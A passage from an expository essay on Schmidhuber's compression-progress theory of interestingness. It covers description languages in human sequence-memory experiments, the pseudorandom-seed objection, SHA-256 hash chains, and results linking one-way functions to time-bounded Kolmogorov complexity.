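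Delahaye and Zenil then repeated the count with 256 elementary cellular automata, which update every cell in a row at once, based on the cell's own value and those of its two neighbours. The two rankings were similar, and both tended to place a string close to its mirror image and to the string with its zeros and ones exchanged. After they merged such strings into groups, the rankings for three-bit strings matched perfectly.

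That match is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the eight strings form only three groups, and two unrelated rankings of three items agree one time in six. Delahaye and Zenil acknowledge that some of the symmetry also comes from the design, because every machine ran on both kinds of tape, but they report that the frequencies stayed stable when they varied the number of steps and the sample of machines.

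They propose counting a set of machines as natural if the machines' output frequencies converge. But choosing the machines is again choosing a language, because somebody has to decide how many states to allow, what the tape contains at the start and which cells count as output. Agreement between two families does not remove this choice, for the reason given in Müller's renaming argument. Suppose we exchange 000 and 001 in everything that both families print. The renamed rankings agree with each other exactly as well as the originals did, but both now make 001 one of the two simplest strings. Most people would reject the renamed machines as contrived, but they would be relying on a judgement that the convergence test was supposed to replace.

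Zenil and colleagues point out that ordinary compression programs have the same problem, because there is no reason to choose one over another. The scores that Morfoisse and colleagues list for eight-symbol patterns, four of which appear here, show the size of the additive constant.

| Pattern | Stay, change and repeat | List of runs | Estimate from small machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABABABAB | 5 | 8 | 19.84 |
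| AAAABBBB | 6 | 4.64 | 21.9 |
| AABBAABB | 6 | 6.34 | 22.62 |
| ABAABBBA | 13 | 6.58 | 21.82 |

The estimates from small machines are all more than twice as long as the patterns and differ from one another by less than three bits. By these estimates, the repetitive AABBAABB is slightly more complex than the irregular ABAABBBA, but in the stay-and-change language it is less than half as complex.

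### A language simple enough to compute

A universal machine is in one respect too powerful to represent a human observer. The first forty binary digits of π have a short program, but people see no pattern in them. In *LT2C2*, Romano, Sigman and Figueira (2013) therefore designed a language that can describe every string of bits but can express only the kind of regularity that people might notice. Psychologists use the term "language of thought" for such a hypothetical inner language, in which the mind builds complex descriptions from simple parts.

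LT²C² has two kinds of instruction, one that prints a bit and one that repeats a piece of program n times. In its basic version, printing a bit adds 1 to a description's score and repeating adds the base-10 logarithm of n. Written out in full, 1001001001 scores 10. Described as "100 three times, then 1", it scores 4.5, and as "1, then (0 twice, then 1) three times", it scores 3.8. Because the language isn't universal, a computer can find the lowest-scoring description of any string in a reasonable time, whereas no algorithm can compute K for every string.

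Romano and colleagues asked 38 people with programming experience and knowledge of the theory of randomness to produce random sequences by pressing the left or right arrow key 120 times in each of four blocks. Even so, their sequences had an average description length of 48.4, compared with 53.0 for a pseudorandom generator and 53.9 for bits from atmospheric noise. A program that always predicted the continuation with the shorter description was right for 56 per cent of the key presses, but did no better than chance on the other two sources.

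Romano and colleagues also suspected that each person has a slightly different language. When they adjusted the parameters to each participant, the success rate rose to 58 per cent. They fitted the parameters on the first 80 presses of each sequence and tested them on the last 80, so the two sets shared 40 presses, which may have inflated the success rate. But the same procedure produced no significant improvement on the generator or the noise, which suggests that at least some of the individual differences were real.

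### Remembering sixteen tones

The stay-and-change language comes from a larger study, *A theory of memory for binary sequences* (Planton, van Kerkoerle and colleagues, 2021). The researchers adapted their earlier language for positions on an octagon to just two positions. They fixed its instructions and their weights in advance instead of fitting them to the new data. The published scores are consistent with a weight of 2 for each instruction and 1 for each digit of a repeat count.

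In the first of five experiments, listeners heard a sixteen-tone sequence eight times and tried to remember it. They then heard it 36 more times and pressed a key whenever they noticed a wrong tone. Twelve of these presentations had a high tone in place of a low one or the reverse. Another six contained a tone of a new pitch, which a listener can detect without remembering the sequence. Planton and colleagues combined speed and errors into one score, measured in milliseconds, with higher scores for worse performance.

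Average scores for the switched tones on the ten sequences had a correlation of 0.98 with the length of the shortest description. On the hardest material, listeners detected only 41 per cent of the switched tones. Four very different-looking sequences, ranging from a simple alternation of A and B to eight As followed by eight Bs, all have a shortest description of length 6, which correctly predicted that they would be about equally easy. In the list-of-runs language, the description length is 16 for the alternation and only about 6.3 for the two blocks of eight.

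Shorter sequences gave weaker results. The last column of the table shows how much the score rose per unit of description length, after correcting for surprise (how rare the transition to the wrong tone was within that sequence).

| Tones | Sequences | Participants | Rise in score per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10 | 28 | 52 ms |
| 12 | 12 | 20 | 24 ms |
| 8 | 35 | 32 | 11 ms |
| 6 | 31, without AAAAAA | 23 | 1.4 ms, not significant |

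Planton and colleagues suggest that people can hold six tones in working memory without compressing them. In their fifth experiment, 18 people heard some eight-item sequences as tones and saw them as coloured patterns flashed one after another. Description length predicted performance for both the tones and the patterns.

Planton and colleagues compared their measure, description length in the stay-and-change language, with six others: the list of runs, the estimate from small machines, the number of different substrings that Lempel-Ziv compression finds, the entropy of neighbouring pairs, the number of symmetrical stretches, and a measure of how much a sequence changes within its substrings. They judged the statistical models by the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra adjustable parameters. Description length beat all six. On sequences of six, eight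 and twelve tones, with surprise included in every model, it led the next best measure, the count of symmetries, by 43 points and the estimate from small machines by 51. Estimates from small machines were not available for the sixteen-tone sequences, because such machines hardly ever print a particular string of that length.

The lead is slight in a simpler comparison of average scores across all lengths, where the correlation was 0.82 for the stay-and-change language and 0.81 for the measure of change. The researchers also chose the longer sequences, and they acknowledge that a different selection might favour another measure. Their language also fitted best on the shorter sequences, where this concern applies less because they used every possible six-tone pattern and every eight-tone pattern with equal numbers of As and Bs.

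A revised version of the language, which keeps every run of identical tones whole, did even better. Without this restriction, the shortest description of ABBAAB is a pair of different tones three times over (AB BA AB), with a length of 5. This splits the double B and the double A, and keeping them whole raises the length to 9. Planton and colleagues tried the restriction after listeners found a similar twelve-tone sequence much harder than predicted. They think that people first group identical tones and then look for repetitions among the groups, because there are far too many possible descriptions to search. If so, people often miss the shortest description even in their own language. Schmidhuber's formula counts the bits an observer actually uses, so for a human listener it would count the longer description.

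### Different material and growing vocabularies

The study of children tests the restriction on data other than those that suggested it. Morfoisse and colleagues played pairs of eight-tone melodies to 528 French schoolchildren aged four to eight and asked whether the two were the same. Among first and second graders, the version that keeps runs whole predicted errors better than seven other measures. The younger children were close to guessing, and no measure explained their errors.

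The same children also compared rows of eight animals, shown all at once, that followed the same patterns as the melodies. This time the list of runs best predicted the older children's errors, and neither version of the stay-and-change language predicted them. In the best-fitting language, ABABABAB is therefore simpler than AAAABBBB when the children hear the patterns but more complex when they see them. Morfoisse and colleagues suspect that the children looked only at the last four animals, where the changes always occurred, and so had little to compress. Each comparison used only eight patterns, so the exact ranking of the measures is uncertain.

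A person's description language may also change with experience. Zhou, Nagy and colleagues (2026), in *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning*, model a listener who builds up a library of reusable routines. The notes D, E, F, G, for example, become "go up three steps from D". The listener can then refer to a stored routine instead of spelling it out again, so later melodies that use it take fewer bits. The model has one library for the current melody and another that carries over between melodies. It also lets the listener accept some wrong notes in return for a shorter program, so its bit counts are not description lengths for exact recall.

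Ninety-six people learned five melodies in segments of about fifteen notes and played each segment back from memory. The model with two libraries fit 53 of them best. A model with a single library was best for 21, a fixed grammar for 17, and models based on simple repetition for five. People made more mistakes on segments that had longer descriptions in the library at that point, even after Zhou and colleagues allowed for general practice. Description lengths from the fixed grammar and a simple count of repeated notes also predicted mistakes, so the mistakes alone can't distinguish the growing library from these alternatives. If the model is right, two people who start with the same language and hear the same melodies in a different order can end up with different languages.

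### Memory and pleasure

A language measured in this way could replace the arbitrary reference machine in Schmidhuber's formula, at least for one kind of observer and one kind of material. The brain need not store melodies in that language. *The detection of algebraic auditory structures emerges with self-supervised learning* reports that a neural network also needs more tones to pick up a sequence's structure when the sequence has a longer description in such a language. The same sequences can evidently be difficult for systems with different internal mechanisms.

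These experiments also do not test whether people enjoy compression progress. They measure how hard a sequence is to remember, which depends on the length of its description, while interestingness is the change in that length. In the stay-and-change language, sixteen tones written out one by one have a description length of 32. The shortest descriptions in the first experiment ranged from 6 for the simplest sequences to 23 for the hardest. A listener who began with the literal version and found the shortest one would reduce the length by 26 for a simple sequence and by 9 for the hardest, so the simple one would be more interesting. Another listener might recognise the alternation at once, leaving no description to shorten. Planton and colleagues asked some participants to rate how complex the sequences were, but not how much they liked them or which they would choose to hear again.

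*Preferences for pitch sequence complexity are consistent with an inverted U-shape* examines liking in both humans and parrots and finds that sequences of medium complexity are liked most. It measures complexity as the average unexpectedness of each tone given the tones before it. Listeners might prefer medium complexity because it offers them the most to learn, or because they like moderate surprise. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would have to track how each listener's description of a sequence shortens over repeated hearings and check whether liking follows the reduction in length.

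## A pseudorandom string and its seed: how the gain depends on what is counted

An agent that learns the seed of a pseudorandom string can shorten its description by almost the string's entire length in one step, while a listener who finds the pattern in a sixteen-tone melody can save a couple of dozen units at most. Steve Rayhawk turned this into an objection to Schmidhuber's definition in a personal communication in 2009. *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (2010), a two-page conference paper by Moshe Looks, then at Google, presents the objection as a thought experiment.

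An agent has access to a random seed of n bits but has not looked at it. A good generator expands the seed into a sequence of 2ⁿ bits. The agent's computing power is limited, so it finds no pattern and has to store all 2ⁿ bits. It then looks up the seed and replaces the whole sequence with the seed and the generator's code, which together take n bits plus a constant. By Schmidhuber's formula the agent has made enormous progress, and a larger n makes the progress as large as anyone likes. Looks remarks that it would be "very uninteresting to most people". (The exponent drops out when the paper is copied as plain text, so that the length reads "2n". But Looks's notation ignores constant factors, and his contrast with n makes sense only for 2ⁿ.)

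Looks argues that how strong the objection is depends on how the agent weighs a program's length against its running time, and on which programs it can find. To see how much these choices matter in a smaller example, suppose a generator turns a 128-bit seed into a million bits of output. Its program is 4,000 bits long, including the instruction to stop after a million bits, and takes 100 steps per output bit. The agent knows the generator from the start. The table gives the gain from learning the seed under five ways of counting. The figures are new calculations and do not come from Looks.

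| What counts as the cost of the string | Bits before the agent learns the seed | Bits afterwards | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest program, no time limit | 4,128 | 4,128 | 0 |
| Shortest program that finishes within a billion steps | 4,128 | 4,128 | 0 |
| Best program the agent can write, running time free | 4,460 | 4,128 | 332 |
| Best program the agent can write, plus log₂ of its running time | 4,602 | 4,155 | 447 |
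| Best description the agent can find and use | 1,000,000 | 4,128 | 995,872 |

### The shortest program, with and without a time limit

The generator with the seed written into it is a 4,128-bit program that prints the string. K(x) is therefore 4,128 bits, or less if a shorter program exists. Either way, learning the seed gains nothing, because K is a minimum over all programs, including those that nobody has found, and so K(x) is the same before and after the agent looks up the seed.

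The conditional complexity of the string given the seed is about 4,000 bits, which is 128 bits lower. That would be a gain only for an agent that could consult the seed without storing it, because recovering the string later requires storing the seed, which adds the 128 bits back to the total.

Schmidhuber's observer has limited computing power, but adding a time limit does not solve the problem. The generator prints the string in only 100 million steps, so with a limit of a billion steps, K^t(x) is also 4,128. Finzi and colleagues state the general result that, for a generator with a k-bit seed and an output length fixed in advance, the polynomial-time-bounded complexity of any output is at most k plus a constant.

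A much tighter time limit does raise the complexity. In ten million steps, the generator can produce at most the first 100,000 bits, so a program that relies on it has to store the other 900,000 directly. Learning the seed still gains nothing, because it doesn't give an agent more time to run the generator. The gain in K^t is zero at every limit because K^t, like K, is a minimum over programs, whether or not anyone knows them.

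This affects how to interpret the drops in K^t that Herrmann and Schmidhuber treat as breakthroughs. For this string, the drop is complete at 100 million steps, which take an ordinary processor less than a second. Those steps are enough to unpack the short description, but an observer without the seed would need far more to discover it.

### A program that looks for the seed

The agent can write a short program for the string without knowing the seed. Looks's idea is to store the beginning of the string in a program that searches for the seed. The program tries each of the 2¹²⁸ seeds in turn until the start of the generator's output matches the stored bits. It then runs the generator from that seed and prints the full million bits.

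The stored beginning has to be somewhat longer than the seed, or a wrong seed might match it by chance. With 160 bits, the probability that any wrong seed matches is about one in four billion. If the search instructions take 300 bits, the whole program is 4,000 + 300 + 160 = 4,460 bits long. Once the agent learns the seed, it can drop the search instructions and store the 128-bit seed instead of the 160-bit beginning, which saves 332 bits.

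If the output grows to a billion bits, these savings change only by the few bits needed to write down the new length. Looks therefore calls the seed "superfluous" when running time is not counted. He assumes that the agent may use any primitive recursive program, roughly one in which every loop has a limit set before it starts. A loop over all the seeds meets this condition.

Writing the search program takes almost no time, but running it is infeasible, so the agent can't check that it works. It has to rely on knowing that the string came from this generator. Rayhawk's agent knows this, but an agent that received the same million bits from an unknown source would take a great risk by deleting them and keeping only the search program. If the bits had come from coin tosses, the search would end without a match and the data would be lost.

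### Adding the logarithm of the running time

Looks also considers a measure that includes running time. Schmidhuber gives two measures in the appendix to his 2008 paper. One is the program's length, and the other adds the logarithm of the running time, as in Levin complexity, so saving one bit counts as much as halving the time. For the example, the Levin complexity is at most 4,128 + log₂(100,000,000), or about 4,155, whether or not the agent has seen the seed, so the gain would again be zero if the agent used the Levin complexity itself as its measure.

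Moshe Looks instead compares the best programs the agent could write before and after it learns the seed. Testing every seed takes on the order of n2ⁿ steps. He scores the best program at about n + log n without the seed and about n with it, so the gain is only logarithmic in n.

Both of these totals are too low, but the omissions cancel, so the gain for Looks's sequence of 2ⁿ bits is still about log₂ n. The search program's total should be about 2n + log₂ n, because the stored beginning takes about n bits and the logarithm of n2ⁿ is n + log₂ n. Correcting only this total would make the gain slightly more than n. The total with the seed should be about 2n instead of n, because printing 2ⁿ bits takes at least 2ⁿ steps, which adds another n even when the agent knows the seed.

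For shorter outputs, the result is different. The following recalculation is also new and not part of Looks's paper. Let N be the length of the output, and measure time by the number of bits the generator has to produce. The search program produces about n bits for each of 2ⁿ seeds and then N bits of output, while the program with the seed produces only the N bits. Apart from a constant for the search instructions, the gain is

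log₂(n2ⁿ + N) − log₂ N = log₂(1 + n2ⁿ/N).

When N is 2ⁿ, this equals log₂(1 + n), in agreement with Looks. When N grows only as a power of n, the gain is close to n + log₂ n − log₂ N, which is roughly linear in n. For a 128-bit seed, the gain is about 127 bits for a 256-bit output and about 115 bits for a million-bit output. It falls to seven bits only when the output has 2¹²⁸ bits. In the example, adding the 115 bits to the 332 saved in program length gives a total of 447.

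Only the shorter outputs matter for Rayhawk's objection. A pseudorandom generator has to withstand only efficient tests, which could not even read 2ⁿ bits. An agent that can process 2ⁿ bits may well be able to find the seed by itself, because trying every seed takes only about n times as many steps as generating the sequence once. Rayhawk's agent needs an output that is long compared with the seed but very short compared with the number of possible seeds, and Looks's logarithmic estimate fails for such an output.

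Even so, a gain of 447 bits is tiny beside the million bits of the string. The search program would need about 5 × 10⁴² steps, which add 142 bits to the measure because it takes the logarithm of the running time. The measure comes from Levin's universal search, which finds a program of length l and running time τ in about 2ˡ × τ steps. The logarithm of that number is l + log₂ τ. A Levin complexity of 4,155 therefore corresponds to a blind search of about 2⁴¹⁵⁵ steps. Such a search is indeed hopeless, but treating 4,155 as a length in bits makes the string look highly compressible.

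### What a limited agent gains

The last row of the table counts a description only if the agent can find it and can also use it to recover the string. At a trillion seeds a second, a year's search has about one chance in 10¹⁹ of finding the seed, so the expected saving is around a ten-trillionth of a bit. The agent has no better method against a good generator, so it stores the million bits. After it looks up the seed it needs only 4,128 bits, and the gain is 995,872. (If the history that the agent has to store includes the seed, the old cost rises by 128 bits and the gain is exactly 996,000.)

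A 128-bit message saved the agent nearly a million bits of storage. In Kolmogorov's sense, the message contained almost no new information for this agent, because the generator and the string together already determined the seed. But without the message, finding the seed would have required a search that the agent could never have completed.

How much an agent gains from learning part of the seed depends sharply on its resources. If it learns 100 of the 128 bits, it has about 270 million seeds left to try, which takes less than a millisecond, and it makes the whole gain. If it learns 64 bits, the search takes up to seven months. If it learns only 40, the search takes up to ten million years, and in practice the agent gains nothing. Learning one more bit halves the search time, as does doubling the computer's speed. An agent with a fast enough computer could therefore make the same 995,872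 bits of progress without being told the rest of the seed.

Looks concludes that the objection does not apply to an agent that ignores running time. He adds that this is little help, because Schmidhuber intended the principle for agents that are too limited to try every seed. Looks proposes weighting progress by the importance of the data and giving pseudorandom sequences a weight of zero. Without a remedy like this, an agent that seeks compression progress has a reason to produce pseudorandom strings for itself.

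### Running a description and finding one

Time-bounded complexity limits how long a program may run but not how long someone may take to find it. *Witness Complexity of Short Descriptions* (Buono, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, presents this difference as a game. Player A, who knows the string, chooses a description of nearly minimal length, and player B runs it. Only B's running time counts. In the example, A passes on the generator and the seed. B then needs at least a million steps, the minimum for printing the string, and at most the 100 million that the generator takes. The string is easy by this measure, although an agent that had to find the description without being given the seed would make no progress.

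Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, prove that this difference is closely tied to the foundations of cryptography. They construct a function f that takes a length ℓ and a long string of bits, runs the first ℓ bits as a program for t steps, and outputs ℓ together with whatever the program printed. Computing f only requires running a given program, while inverting f requires finding an ℓ-bit program that prints a given string within t steps. Anyone who could invert f reliably could find the shortest program that prints a string within the time limit by trying ℓ = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the inversion succeeded.

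By their theorem, one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is mildly hard to compute on average. Mildly hard means that, for some polynomial p, every efficient algorithm gets K^t wrong on at least a fraction 1/p(n) of the n-bit strings once n is large enough. The equivalence holds for every polynomial time limit t(n) ≥ (1 + ε)n, where ε is a positive constant. It also holds if the algorithm has to produce the shortest program as well as its length.

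The hardness has to be mild because a string's length is already a very good estimate of K^t for most strings. For the string in the example, this estimate is wrong by 995,872 bits.

One direction of the proof builds on earlier work by Kabanets and Cai and by Allender and others. A generator's output always has low K^t if t is long enough for the generator to finish, while a string of coin tosses almost always has high K^t. An efficient algorithm that computed K^t correctly for every string would therefore distinguish the two and break the generator.

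An algorithm that makes occasional mistakes is harder to deal with. The outputs of the example's generator are so rare among million-bit strings that an algorithm could be wrong about all of them and still be right almost everywhere. Liu and Pass solve this with a generator that lengthens its seed by only a small multiple of log n bits and preserves nearly all of the seed's randomness. Its outputs make up a large enough share of all strings that a mostly correct algorithm cannot be wrong about all of them.

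*One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) extends the contrast to infinite sequences. It compares polynomial-time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity with polynomial-time dimension, which measures how unpredictable a sequence is to an efficient gambler who bets on each successive bit. If one-way functions exist, the two measures differ for some sequences.

A limit on running time thus doesn't make the string look random if it leaves the generator enough time. A limit on the time for finding a description can, but whether it is enough alone depends on what the agent knows. An agent that knows where the string came from can write the search program at once, and only a limit on running time rules that program out. An agent that cannot tell the string from coin tosses is worse off, even with no limit on how long its descriptions can run.

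Zimand (2024), in *On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression*, proves a result about agents of the second kind. He considers a source that is equally likely to output n random bits or a generator's n-bit expansion of a short seed. The seed is no longer than n^(1/3) bits, which is 100 bits when n is a million. Suppose an efficient compressor came within a small margin of K(x) at least 99 per cent of the time on strings from this source. Its estimate of a string's complexity could then be used as a test that labels the string "generator" if the estimate is at most √n, or 1,000 bits in this case, and "random" otherwise. Zimand shows that, for large n, the test would label at least 57 per cent of the generator's outputs "generator", but only about 45 per cent of the random strings. A gap of that size would break the generator, so no such compressor exists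 if one-way functions exist.

Zimand also proves the converse, that one-way functions exist if near-optimal compression is hard on average for some source that an efficient program can sample. The proof uses his earlier result with Bruno Bauwens that an efficient randomised algorithm, given a string and a good estimate of its Kolmogorov complexity, can compress the string to nearly that length. With this algorithm, an agent that had the million bits and knew only the number 4,128 could produce a short program for them without knowing the generator or the seed. The theorem doesn't limit that program's running time, so the agent might be no more able to use it than the search program. But for an agent that may write arbitrarily slow programs, the hard part is discovering that the string is compressible at all.

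Some measures avoid these problems by describing the generator's outputs as a whole rather than one string at a time. *Inaccessible Entropy I* (2020), for example, notes that the outputs have real entropy no greater than the length of the seed but pseudoentropy equal to their own length.

Better algorithms can speed up the search for a seed, but the known general improvements are modest. Quanta Magazine (2024) reports that compression problems were among the few for which researchers knew no method even slightly faster than guess-and-check, until two groups independently found one in November 2023. Hirahara, Ilango and Williams's *Beating Brute Force for Compression Problems* considers the task of finding the shortest input y for which an efficient function f gives f(y) = x. If that input has ℓ bits, trying every candidate takes about 2^ℓ times the running time of f. The paper proves that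 Boolean circuits can solve this problem with a size of 2^(4ℓ/5) times a polynomial in that running time. For a 128-bit seed, this reduces the exponential factor from 2¹²⁸ to about 2¹⁰². Even without the polynomial factor, a machine performing a trillion operations a second would need about 200 billion years. Lengthening the seed to 160 bits would restore the exponential factor to 2¹²⁸.

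## A chain of hashes: whether an observer can tell hidden structure from noise

A string can look like noise even when nothing about it is secret. SHA-256 is a public hash function that turns any input into 256 bits. We can produce a million-bit string by hashing the number zero, then repeatedly hashing the latest result, and joining the outputs in order. This takes 3,907 hashes, which an ordinary processor computes in a few milliseconds. Python's standard library includes SHA-256, so a Python program that produces the string needs only about a hundred characters, or 800 bits.

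The string should pass every practical test of randomness. Such tests look for flaws such as an excess of ones, repeated blocks and correlations between nearby bits, and SHA-256 would be a poor hash function if its outputs had them. Arboi (2020) described a generator closely related to the hash chain in *Dieharder & symmetric cryptosystems*, a message to a cryptography mailing list. It joined a counter to a constant string and hashed the two with SHA-1, an older hash function. The output passed all the tests in the Dieharder collection, even though anyone who knew the method could predict every bit. NIST, the US standards agency, cautions in *A Statistical Test Suite* that no set of statistical tests can replace experts trying to break a generator.

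### Three observers

An observer that knows the recipe stores the string as 800 bits from the start. It has nothing left to learn, so it finds the string as uninteresting as any other familiar pattern.

Suppose an observer knows SHA-256 but doesn't know the starting value or that the string is a chain. At first it stores all million bits. But each 256-bit block is the hash of the block before it, so if the observer tries hashing the first block, it will get the second. Two unrelated blocks would match this way with a probability of only 1 in 2²⁵⁶. The observer can then store just the first block and the rule, which together take about 1,056 bits. If it later guesses that the chain began with zero, it no longer needs to store the first block, which saves another 256 bits.

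The starting value therefore hardly matters. If the chain had begun with 256 coin tosses, the observer could not have recovered them, but it would not have needed to, because the first block determines all the others. The observer could also detect the chain without knowing which hash function to use or where the blocks begin. With a hundred hash functions, 256 offsets and ten input formats, it has 256,000 combinations to try, which takes about a second.

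An observer who knows neither the recipe nor the hash function is much worse off, because it would have to invent the function. SHA-256 mixes its input in 64 rounds of shifts, additions and logical operations, and nothing visible in the string suggests any of them. In practice the observer keeps the literal copy and makes no progress.

| Observer | Bits at first | Bits after searching | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
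| Knows the recipe | 800 | 800 | 0 |
| Knows SHA-256 but not the starting value | 1,000,000 | 800 | 999,200 |
| Knows neither | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |

Suppose the complete program takes 4,000 bits in a plain machine language with no built-in hash functions. The observer who knows neither would gain 996,000 bits from being shown this program, about as much as an agent gains from learning the 128-bit seed of a million-bit pseudorandom string.

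### An idea and a secret

The two gains are similar in size, but the observer is missing the method behind the hash chain and the secret seed behind the seeded string. This difference affects how many programs an exhaustive search would have to try, and the table gives approximate counts for both strings. Its middle row assumes a language with 1,024 commands, in which either method can be written in five ten-bit commands.

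| What the observer knows | Candidates for the hash chain | Candidates for the seeded string |
|---|---|---|
| The exact method | 1 | 2¹²⁸ |
| A language in which the method takes five commands | 2⁵⁰ | 2¹⁷⁸ |
| A plain machine language in which the method takes 4,000 bits | 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ | 2⁴¹²⁸ |

Searching 2⁵⁰ candidates at a trillion a second takes about 19 minutes, while searching 2¹²⁸ is out of reach. In a plain machine language, however, finding the idea by blind search is far harder than finding a seed for a known generator. A missing idea can therefore be much easier or much harder to find than a missing secret, depending on the observer's language.

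A better language cannot shorten the descriptions of seeds in the same way, because by the counting argument no language can shorten more than a tiny share of them by more than a few bits. An observer can also reuse an idea. Once it has learned SHA-256, it can recognise every other chain made with that function, but each new string from a seeded generator requires a new seed.

Under cryptographic definitions, a generator's output counts as pseudorandom only if it depends on a secret. In the definition that Finzi and colleagues use, a test may use a hint of any polynomial length. The hint can depend on the length of the seed but not on the seed itself, so it may contain the code for SHA-256 or any other useful idea. A hash chain fails this definition even if it starts from a random value, because a test can hash the first block and compare the result with the second. Hashing a secret key together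 with each block could make the chain resist such a test, but the chain would then be another seeded generator.

### Recognising a string that has a short program

An observer that hasn't thought of a hash chain would still benefit from knowing that the string has a short program, because it could then work on that string and ignore coin tosses. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) distinguishes between a decision problem and a search problem. The decision problem is to say whether some program of at most s bits prints a given string within t steps. The search problem is to find such a program. In principle, an efficient method for the decision problem need not solve the search problem.

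Liu and Pass proved in 2020 that one-way functions exist if and only if K^t, a measure of compressibility, is mildly hard to compute on average. Mildly hard means that, for some polynomial p, every efficient algorithm gets K^t wrong on at least a 1/p(n) share of strings of length n.

To show that the hardness of computing K^t gives a one-way function, Liu and Pass use the function described earlier, which runs an ℓ-bit program and outputs ℓ along with the result. An inverter for this function yields a method for computing K^t. But the inverter only has to work well on the outputs of random programs, while the method has to be right for most strings of coin tosses.

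Suppose the shortest program for an n-bit string z has w bits. The function outputs w and z whenever its random input selects the length w, with probability about 1/n, and then that program, with probability 2⁻ʷ. Since w exceeds n by at most a constant, the function outputs the right pair for every string at least about 1/n times as often as coin tosses would produce the string. So if the inverter fails on many strings, it must also fail often on the function's outputs. Ignoring a constant factor, if n is 1,000 and the inverter fails less than once in a million attempts, the method gets K^t wrong for fewer than one string in a thousand.

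This shows only that the function is weakly one-way, meaning that every efficient inverter fails noticeably often. Yao published a theorem in 1982 showing that any such function can be converted into a fully one-way function.

In the other direction, Liu and Pass use a one-way function to build a generator that adds only a few bits to its seed. Suppose it stretches 1,000 bits to 1,080, and every seed gives a different output. The outputs then make up a fraction 2⁻⁸⁰ of all 1,080-bit strings, or about 1/n⁸ for n = 1,080. An algorithm that got K^t wrong on at most a fraction 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of all these strings would be wrong on at most about one output in a million. Ignoring the fixed length of the generator's code, each output has a program of 1,000 bits, whereas a string of coin tosses almost always needs more than 1,060. The algorithm would therefore distinguish the generator's outputs from coin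 tosses.

Known generators built from an arbitrary one-way function lose too much of the seed's randomness for this argument. Liu and Pass therefore use a generator that has to work only for a sufficiently large share of its seeds.

### What the theorem rules out

If one-way functions exist, no efficient procedure can reliably sort compressible strings from incompressible ones on average. A reliable procedure must do more than be nearly right for almost every string, because a program that always gives a string's length as its estimate of K^t already does that without ever identifying a string worth working on. Liu and Pass show that an efficient algorithm that did only slightly better than this trivial estimate could break one-way functions.

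An observer might prefer a program that sometimes answers "don't know" but is never wrong. Liu and Pass point out that if pseudorandom generators exist, such a program must answer "don't know" often. A generator's outputs are compressible, so the program never calls them incompressible. If it called even one per cent of coin-toss strings incompressible, that answer would distinguish them from the generator's outputs, which no efficient program can do. An efficient program that is never wrong can therefore certify only a negligible share of random strings as incompressible, and an observer with limited time can almost never rule out that more work would find structure in a noise-like string.

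Recognising hidden structure and finding it are also largely equivalent here. The theorem covers both computing the length of the shortest program and finding the program itself, so an efficient method for one task exists exactly when it exists for the other, on average over random strings. Goldberg and colleagues describe several further results in which a procedure that separates structured objects from random ones is enough to build a learning algorithm. A general method for detecting hidden structure would therefore be close to a general method for learning it.

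The difficulty remains when the measure also includes running time. Liu and Pass (2021) prove a similar equivalence for Levin complexity in *On the Possibility of Basing Cryptography on EXP ≠ BPP*.

In *One-Way Functions and Boundary Hardness of Randomized Time-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity*, Liu and Pass study the narrower problem of distinguishing strings that cannot be shortened from strings that can be shortened by only a few bits, at most about 20 for a million-bit string. They show that one-way functions exist if and only if no efficient algorithm gets every such case right. The exact statement allows a longer running time for one group than for the other. It also requires either a measure in which programs may use random bits or a standard assumption about removing randomness from algorithms. The hash chain is not one of these cases because it can be shortened by 996,000 bits.

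### Data that somebody made

The files an observer meets are rarely uniform random strings. Liu and Pass (2023), in *One-way Functions and Hardness of (Probabilistic) Time-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity*, extend the equivalence to any source whose data an efficient program can generate from random bits. If K^t is mildly hard on average for even one such source, one-way functions exist. They prove this for a variant of K^t in which the compressor and decompressor share a long random string that does not count towards the description length. Under a standard assumption about removing randomness, the result also holds for K^t itself.

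*Hardness on Any Samplable Distribution Suffices* (Ilango, Ren and Santhanam, 2021) shows that one-way functions exist if and only if approximating K is hard for data from some efficient source. Liu and Pass observe that the program producing such data must itself be a one-way function, so it must be infeasible to recover its random input from its output.

The hash chain from zero has no random input, so a source that always produces it is easy to handle: a program can have the right complexity estimate built in. A chain that starts from a random 256-bit value hides its input, but an observer who knows SHA-256 can still estimate its complexity at once. These theorems concern only whether an efficient method exists, and in both cases one does. They do not measure how hard the method is to think of, which is the whole difficulty for an observer who has never heard of hashing.

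### If one-way functions do not exist

Without one-way functions, there would be no pseudorandom generators and no secure encryption with a short shared key. Observers could also compress data much better. Liu and Pass call this a "win-win" because either one-way functions exist, or an efficient algorithm, given a shared random string, finds the best way to compress nearly every string from any efficient source.

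Zimand's proof shows how a compressor could work in such a world. It would first estimate the probability that the source produces the string x. If that probability is 2⁻ᵏ, K(x) is usually close to k, because one can describe x by its position in a list of the source's strings, ordered from most to least probable. Going through the list would take far too long, but without one-way functions an efficient algorithm can estimate the probability directly for most strings. The compressor then passes the estimate of K(x) to Bauwens and Zimand's algorithm, which produces a program of nearly that length. The proof guarantees success only for infinitely many string lengths, not all.

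An observer could predict data in addition to compressing it. Liu and Pass recount Impagliazzo and Levin's 1990 result that one-way functions exist if and only if universal extrapolation is infeasible. Extrapolation means reading the beginning of a string and producing a continuation with about the same probabilities as the source.

Even so, an observer might never recognise the hash chain. The guarantees allow the compressor to fail on a small fraction of a source's output. Suppose a source generates 4,000-bit programs by choosing each bit at random, and runs them for a limited time. The probability that it generates the program for the hash chain is 2⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰, so the compressor could fail on the chain every time and still meet its guarantee. An algorithm that is efficient in theory may also be too slow to use.

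Goldberg and colleagues note that nobody knows whether easy compression would make other hard problems easy. Pessiland is Impagliazzo's name for a possible world where some problems with quickly checkable solutions are hard on average but one-way functions do not exist. An observer in Pessiland could compress most data from efficient sources and still be unable to solve many scheduling or planning problems.

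### Success on particular kinds of data

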